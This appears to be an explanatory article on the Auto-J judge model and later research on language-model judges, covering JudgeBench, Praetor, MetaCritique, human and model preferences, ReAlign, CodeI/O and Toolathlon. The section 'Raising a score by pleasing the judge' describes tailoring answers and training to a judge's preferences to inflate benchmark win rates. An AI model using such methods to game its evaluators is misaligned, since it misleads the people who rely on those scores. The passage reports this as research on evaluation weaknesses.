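where pₜ(v) is the probability that the model gives to word v at step t. H is low when the model has a clear favourite at each step and high when it spreads its bets. After subtracting the same figure for the original, untrained model, they send the less certain half of the cases to GPT-4. Across four tests this raised the average score from 69.1 for Auto-J alone to 77.2, close to GPT-4's 78.9, for half the API cost.

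### Harder questions and newer judges

People's preferences are a poor guide when the question is hard, because a confident wrong proof can look better than a correct one. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore built 350 pairs of answers, one objectively right and one wrong, to questions on university-level knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, which keeps their style and length similar and limits the effect of a judge's known tendency to favour text from its own model.

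Auto-J scored 36.6%, and it reversed its choice on 43.7% of the pairs when their order changed, so its good consistency on ordinary requests did not carry over to hard ones. On the pairs where it did not reverse itself, it was right about 65% of the time. A judge that guessed afresh in each order would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh on Auto-J when they put random guessing at 50% and describe most fine-tuned judges as falling well below it.

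GPT-4o scored 56.6% on the same pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025 that reasons at length before it answers, scored 80.9%. Leading models have improved much since then, so Auto-J is probably further behind now. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) uses JudgeBench to test a new way of scoring answers.

Fine-tuning can still improve a judge. On JudgeBench, Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and newer base model than Auto-J's, scored 40.9% with only a prompt, while a judge fine-tuned from it scored 53.4%. A reward model built on the same base scored 62.3%, close to the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

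Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Praetor*, provide the most direct comparison between Auto-J and its successors. Their 7-billion-parameter judge, also called Praetor, trained on about 947,000 examples of evaluation. They ran both judges on JudgeBench and on Auto-J's own test, with these agreement rates:

| Judge | Auto-J's test | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 54.6% | 36.1% |
| Praetor | 55.9% | 49.1% |
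| GPT-4o mini | 59.1% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Praetor's base) | 40.8% | 25.6% |

With 200 times as much training data and a better base model, Praetor beat Auto-J by 13 points on the hard questions but by only about one point on Auto-J's own test. The second gap is probably small because people disagree about which of two emails or travel plans is better, which limits how closely any judge can match one set of human labels. Auto-J remains competitive on that kind of request. It gave the same verdict with the two responses in either order 82.9% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o mini (79.9%).

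However, Auto-J is less adaptable than the newer judges. Leng and colleagues found that it kept using its ten-point scale on tests with a five-point scale, so its scores were far from correct even when it ranked the answers sensibly.

On questions with a right answer, Auto-J is limited mostly by the model it is built on. When Tan and colleagues asked models to solve the JudgeBench problems as well as judge answers to them, the two scores were close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Auto-J is built on a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, and it can't reliably judge mathematics or code that the model couldn't have produced itself.

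## What did Li's later research find about judges, and what did he study next?

Li worked on two more papers about evaluation in 2024. In one, part of the Auto-J team developed a method for checking whether a critique is true. In the other, Li's group measured which qualities in an answer people prefer and which ones models prefer, then used the results to raise the score a model judge gave a chatbot. Li's work since 2025 includes training models to predict what code does and using scripts to test agents.

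### Checking a critique point by point

Auto-J's critique test did not penalize false complaints. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test called MetaCritique. Shichao Sun led the work, and four of its six authors, including Li, had co-written the Auto-J paper.

MetaCritique first has GPT-4 write its own answer to the question and its own critique of the answer under review, to serve as references. GPT-4 then splits both critiques into atomic information units, the smallest pieces that make a statement by themselves, and labels each unit, giving its reasons. Precision (P) is the share of the tested critique's units that are factual. Recall (R) is the share of the reference critique's units that the tested critique states or implies. The overall score combines them:

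F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a critic gets a low score if it makes only one safe remark or lists every possible fault.

Auto-J's critique of the grilled-salmon recipe, which Li and colleagues printed in full, is a good example to try this on. Annotators preferred it to five rival models' critiques and rated it equal to a sixth model's. Six of its complaints are enough to show the arithmetic.

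| Auto-J's complaint | True of the recipe? |
|---|---|
| No specific cooking times | No, it gives 5–7 minutes and then 3–4 |
| No specific temperature | Yes, it has only "medium-high heat" |
| Nothing on which salmon to buy | Yes |
| No detailed way to tell when the fish is cooked | Doubtful, since it mentions that the fish should flake easily |
| No sources cited | Yes |
| Nothing on what to do if the fish sticks | Yes |

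If the doubtful complaint counts as false, four of the six complaints are true and precision is 67%. Suppose the reference critique listed four omissions: a temperature in degrees, sticking, the thickness of the fillet and a safe internal temperature. Auto-J's critique covers two of them, so recall is 50% and F1 is 57%. Counting that one doubtful complaint as true would make a large difference, raising precision to 83% and F1 to 62.5%.

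The example also shows a weakness in MetaCritique. Its precision score measures only whether a criticism is true, so pointing out that the recipe cites no sources would count as much as the complaint about cooking times, even though hardly anyone wants citations in a salmon recipe.

### Auto-J's score as a critic

Sun and colleagues used MetaCritique to rank four models and the people who had written critiques for the Shepherd dataset.

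| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 76.43 | 70.65 | 71.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.79 | 64.27 | 68.72 |
| UltraCM | 73.64 | 66.77 | 67.79 |
| People | 83.19 | 60.65 | 64.02 |
| SelFee | 69.56 | 51.05 | 54.22 |

Auto-J was the best of the three open critics on every measure, but its precision was lower than people's. Nearly a quarter of its points were false, compared with about a sixth of theirs. Sun and colleagues conclude that research on open critics should pay more attention to factual accuracy.

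Auto-J's lead over people in F1 deserves less weight. Elsewhere in the study, human critiques averaged 3.3 units and GPT-4's reference critiques averaged 7.0, so people were likely to miss more of the reference however good their remarks were. A critic also gets higher recall by finding the faults GPT-4 tends to mention, and Auto-J learned from GPT-4's critiques. Precision is less affected, though GPT-4 also labelled the units and wrote the answers it checked them against.

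GPT-4 did the labelling well. Two postgraduate students labelled the same units by hand, a third reviewed their work, and GPT-4 matched the result on 85% to 89% of units, about as often as another student did. On model-written critiques, MetaCritique's F1 scores had a correlation of 0.89 with human scores, compared with 0.39 for a plain 1-to-7 rating from GPT-4. This is weaker evidence for MetaCritique over simpler methods than it seems, because the "human" scores were also F1 scores, calculated from GPT-4's references and units, and people had supplied only the labels. GPT-4 was not given that formula for its plain ratings, so they were unlikely to match the scores closely.

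A further experiment avoids that circularity and tests whether critiques with higher MetaCritique scores are more useful for fixing an answer. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise answers by following one of two critiques, and both people and GPT-4 tended to judge the revision better when it followed the higher-scoring critique.

The study covers 100 questions in four areas: question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (whether one statement follows from another). Sun and colleagues left out code, and they acknowledge that recall is a poor measure for creative tasks, because good critics may make quite different suggestions. Auto-J had most clearly beaten GPT-4 as a critic in general communication and functional writing, which the study barely covers.

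### What people and models prefer

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found a wider pattern in users' votes that fits the annotators' tolerance of a false complaint about salmon. They took 5,240 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in which a user had picked a winner, and used Auto-J's classifier to sort most of them into ten broad scenarios. Then they had 32 language models choose between the same answers.

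To find out what lay behind the choices, they defined 29 properties of an answer:

- 21 basic ones, such as being friendly, long, clear or harmless, or admitting limits ("I can't access the internet");
- five that depend on the request, such as supporting the user's stated opinion or correcting the user's mistake;
- three for having fewer severe, moderate or minor errors.

GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers on nearly all of these, and a program counted words to measure length. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each property contributes to a choice between answers A and B:

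P(A preferred) = σ(Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1 if A is better on property i, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much that property affects the judge's choice. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. When two answers differ on only one property, the judge picks the better one with probability σ(αᵢ), so a weight of zero gives an even chance.

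People's preference for fewer severe errors was 62.9%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.53. If the answer with more severe errors is better on a property weighted 0.3, the total falls to 0.23 and the more accurate answer wins only 56% of the time. A few such properties can therefore outweigh severe errors.

| Chance of winning with fewer errors, all else equal | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
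|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |

Users who had expressed an opinion most favoured responses that supported it and least favoured responses that admitted limits. For the same requests, GPT-4-Turbo most favoured responses with fewer severe errors. On code, the three properties people favoured most were novelty, rich information and length, which is alarming because a severe error in code usually means that the program doesn't work.

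These figures probably exaggerate the difference between people and GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo decided what counted as an error, so its preference for fewer errors partly shows that it agrees with itself. Four of the researchers checked its work on 50 pairs and accepted 85% of the errors it had listed. Some of the rest may not have been errors, and users would have been right to ignore those. Users may also have missed real errors, since people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know. The formula assumes that each property acts independently, as Li and colleagues admit, although it still predicted 78% of people's choices and 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's.

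Auto-J was not among the 32 models, but LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the model it was trained from, was. Li and colleagues found that turning a base model into a chatbot usually changed its preferences little. For most model families, the preference weights before and after had an average correlation between 0.84 and 0.96. Models of similar size also had more similar preferences than larger and smaller models did, regardless of which company made them. Auto-J might therefore have kept many of LLaMA's preferences. But it was trained on judgments, and the chatbots in the study mostly weren't, so only a direct test could settle this.

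### Raising a score by pleasing the judge

A developer who knows what a judge prefers can tailor a model's answers to it. Li and colleagues tried this on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4-Turbo's. They added a system message telling the model to show either the three properties the judge most favoured for that kind of request or the three it least favoured. Without this message, GPT-4-Turbo's own win rate is 50%, because its ordinary answers are compared with themselves.

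| Judge | No added message | Three most favoured properties | Three least favoured properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.0% | 81.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.0% | 50.8% | 22.1% |
| Two of the authors (80 requests) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% |

A short message raised the score by 32 points when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, but by less than one point when GPT-4-Turbo was. Other models also gained little with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 9.2% to 11.9%, and LLaMA-2-70B-chat's fell from 13.9% to 13.3%. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers may already have the qualities it favors as a judge, which would leave it little to gain, but that would not explain the other models' results.

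Training had a similar effect. Li and colleagues used their fitted formula instead of the judge to label about 4,000 pairs of answers, then trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, to prefer the winners. Its win rate rose from 6.5% to 17.3% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, but only from 3.1% to 4.1% with GPT-4-Turbo.

The paper concludes that benchmarks with model judges are easy to manipulate. Its evidence for this is strong when the judge is weak. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, a model can easily lose points by showing properties that the judge scores low, but attempts to raise a score, which is what a dishonest developer would want to do, produced only small gains. Some gains can also be deserved, because the properties a judge scores highly can include real strengths, such as fewer severe errors.

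### Newer judges, with people's help removed from the guesswork

Li's team could only find preferences for the 29 properties they had thought of. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, which cites the earlier study, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used software to look for properties instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers. This is a small network that breaks complicated data into a limited number of features. GPT-5.1 then described each feature in words. Of 32 features, 18 had descriptions that passed a statistical check.

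They applied this to 27,734 pairs with three judges from late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with the other models on about 82%, so the judges still share some preferences that people don't have.

The newer study supports Li and colleagues on refusals. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gave answers that complied with harmful requests about six percentage points less credit than people did. The models differed on disclaimers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge to mark answers down for taking a personal stance without mentioning the limits of AI, so people are not alone in disliking such disclaimers.

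Wedgwood and colleagues can't confirm the finding about severe errors, because they removed requests with an objectively correct answer. Their features also predict the judges' choices only modestly, scoring 0.61 to 0.66 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, which leaves much about those choices unexplained. Position still explains part of the remainder, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61% of the time although the order was random.

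### Reformatting the training answers

Li also co-wrote *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), a paper led by Run-Ze Fan of the Auto-J team. It introduces ReAlign, which improves a chatbot's training data by rewriting the answers. The researchers adapted Auto-J's list of scenarios into 46 kinds of task and wrote a preferred format for each. A classifier identifies the task, a web search supplies evidence for some factual questions, and a model such as ChatGPT rewrites the answer to fit the format for that task. ReAlign keeps the original answer if the rewritten one is less than half as long.

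The team used Auto-J and GPT-3.5 to score the results on AlpacaEval because GPT-4 was too expensive. GPT-3.5's evaluations showed an improvement in all six combinations of model and dataset. Auto-J's average rating rose in four, stayed the same in one and fell in one, and no change was larger than 0.14 on its ten-point scale. Even the small gains are hard to interpret because Auto-J was trained with criteria that rewarded tidy layout, which is much of what ReAlign adds.

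The mathematics results don't depend on a judge's preferences, because a program compared the last number in each answer with the correct one. LLaMA-2-13B solved 46.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, after training on the original solutions, and 56.6% after training on the reformatted ones. The reformatted solutions were about two and a half times as long, so format was not the only change, but the paper reports experiments in which a good format helped more than length alone.

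### Predicting what code will do

At DeepSeek, Li worked on CodeI/O, which uses code to teach models to reason. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as turning a large collection of programs into prediction exercises. The model sees a function and must reason in ordinary language to predict either the output for a given input or an input that could have produced a given output.

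One example is a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. Given the list 1, 2, 4, the model should reason its way to 6. Given only the output 6, it should propose one of the many lists that produce it. Running the function shows whether either prediction is right, so nobody has to judge it. The training is meant to let the model practise general skills, such as planning steps or searching through possibilities, separately from the syntax of a programming language.

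Later methods have outperformed CodeI/O at predicting programs' inputs and outputs. *CodeReasoner* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter model beat CodeI/O and another small model by 27% to 40% on this task. In the same paper's more detailed tests, a 7-billion-parameter CodeI/O model scored 60% at predicting a program's output but only 41% at predicting its execution path. Some of its correct outputs may therefore come from faulty reasoning, which checking only the final answer would not catch.

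### Testing agents with scripts

Li shares first authorship of the Tool Decathlon, or Toolathlon, equally with four others. It is a benchmark for agents published in October 2025, and its 108 tasks use 32 applications, including email, spreadsheets and online shops. In one task, the agent has to find students' Python homework in an inbox, run the latest version each student sent, and enter a grade of 10 in the course software if it works or 0 if it doesn't.

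Each task has its own hand-written script instead of a model judge. The script checks whether the agent has succeeded by comparing the final state of the software with the correct one. For questions whose answer changes, such as who Nvidia's shareholders are, the script can look up the current answer. Li and colleagues argue that fixed rules are "far more reliable and reproducible" than having a language model score the record of what the agent did.

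The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks on average. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 51.9% of them, but all three times on only 20.4%. The same script marked every attempt, so the gap can't be due to inconsistent grading by a judge.

The scripts take a lot of work. A graduate student needed four to six hours to build one task, and each round of checking took about five more. Auto-J, by contrast, can assess a new request without preparation. A script also needs a definite correct result to check for, so it couldn't decide which of two Thanksgiving emails is better. The researchers worded their requests vaguely, as real users do, but made sure that the files and records in each task settled what the user wanted.
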